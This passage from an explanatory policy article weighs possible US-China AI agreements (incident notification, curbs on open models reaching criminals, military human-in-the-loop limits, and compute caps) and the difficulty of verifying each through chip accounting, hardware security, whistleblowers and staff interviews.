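| Limits on capability or pace | Choose a measure and design inspections | Count chips, inspect data centers, interview staff | For the US, part of its lead; for China, a faster way to catch up |

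**Incident notification** requires the least from each side. In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) considers the 2026 dialogue and channel to be confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that make rivals less opaque to each other and could prevent accidental escalation. They are not enforced and do not change the balance of power in AI. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests starting with "selective sharing", in which each side provides limited information about worrying incidents, some of it already public.

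Neither country could prove that the other had reported everything. But a serious attack usually has victims, and they may work out where it came from, so a government that hides an incident risks exposure. Engineers at Hugging Face, for example, investigated the attack on their own company.

Bessent's original goal was to keep powerful models away from **criminals and terrorists**. Open models make this harder for both countries to support than it sounds, because criminals can download them as easily as anyone else. ABC News notes that China is pursuing wide global adoption of its open models, while most leading American models are closed, so a strict agreement would burden Chinese companies more. MacCarthy and Schonander recommend leaving open-source policy out of the talks, but that would exclude one of the main ways these groups could get a capable model.

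Compliance with an agreement would be unusually easy to check for open models, since laboratories in each country can download and test the other's models. Scientists would first have to agree on the test and on what score indicates too much danger. Laboratories in both countries have already done similar work, so researchers may be able to contribute the most here.

**Military limits** are much harder to check, because an inspector who examined a drone couldn't know what software it would run the next day. China warned in a 2021 position paper, quoted by Lonergan, that military AI could deepen "strategic miscalculation" and escalate conflicts. Bessent said in November that the two leaders' understanding on human involvement had "nothing to do with competition", AsiaOne reports. But a commander who waits for human approval may lose to one who doesn't, so competition would affect whether each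 side kept its promise in a war. Scientists could at least measure how long an operator needs to judge a recommendation properly, though researchers in China who work outside the military may have little chance to test real systems, and those inside it would need permission to share results.

**Limits on capability or pace** would do the most to prevent loss of control, but would also place the heaviest demands on both governments. According to Baker and colleagues, inspectors must confirm that a country's declared AI work follows the rules and that it has no large-scale undeclared work.

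One method for the first part is compute accounting. Each data center keeps a record of what its chips have done, and inspectors repeat a sample of the work in a facility that both countries trust not to leak secrets. Suppose an agreement bans training runs of more than 3 million chip-hours. A data center with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days. If inspectors can account for 5.2 million, the remaining 2 million are too few for a banned run. But three such data centers would have 6 million unexplained chip-hours, enough for a banned run if the developer could split the training among them. Scher and Thiergart therefore think inspectors might have to monitor even relatively small data centers. The limit would also have to fall over time, because developers would need less computing power to reach the same capability as training methods improve.

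Counting chips is the easiest place to begin, because inspectors could do it immediately if governments let them in. Scher and Thiergart found that the vast majority of the methods they studied needed years of research first. A limit on computing power also doesn't prove that a model is safe, so inspectors would have to test the model and confirm that it was the one the company used. Some chips can run an agreed test without revealing the model or the test data, though a determined government might be able to defeat their security.

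Baker and colleagues describe six approaches that could reinforce each other. Three are technical: security features inside chips, devices that monitor the data passing between them, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three are whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and ordinary intelligence work. The technical methods can probably be evaded until research improves them, while whistleblower programs and interviews could start much sooner.

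The researchers' worries could matter a great deal, because an engineer who believes that a secret training run might end in disaster has a reason to report it. A large run is also harder to hide if many of the people working on it feel the same way. But a researcher in Hangzhou who told foreign inspectors about a violation would face far greater danger than one in San Francisco, and any serious inspection program would have to protect people from their own government. Inspectors interviewing staff at a Chinese laboratory would also need to speak Chinese and understand how engineers build frontier models. China-origin researchers in the United States would be obvious candidates, if Washington trusted them with the job and Beijing let them in.
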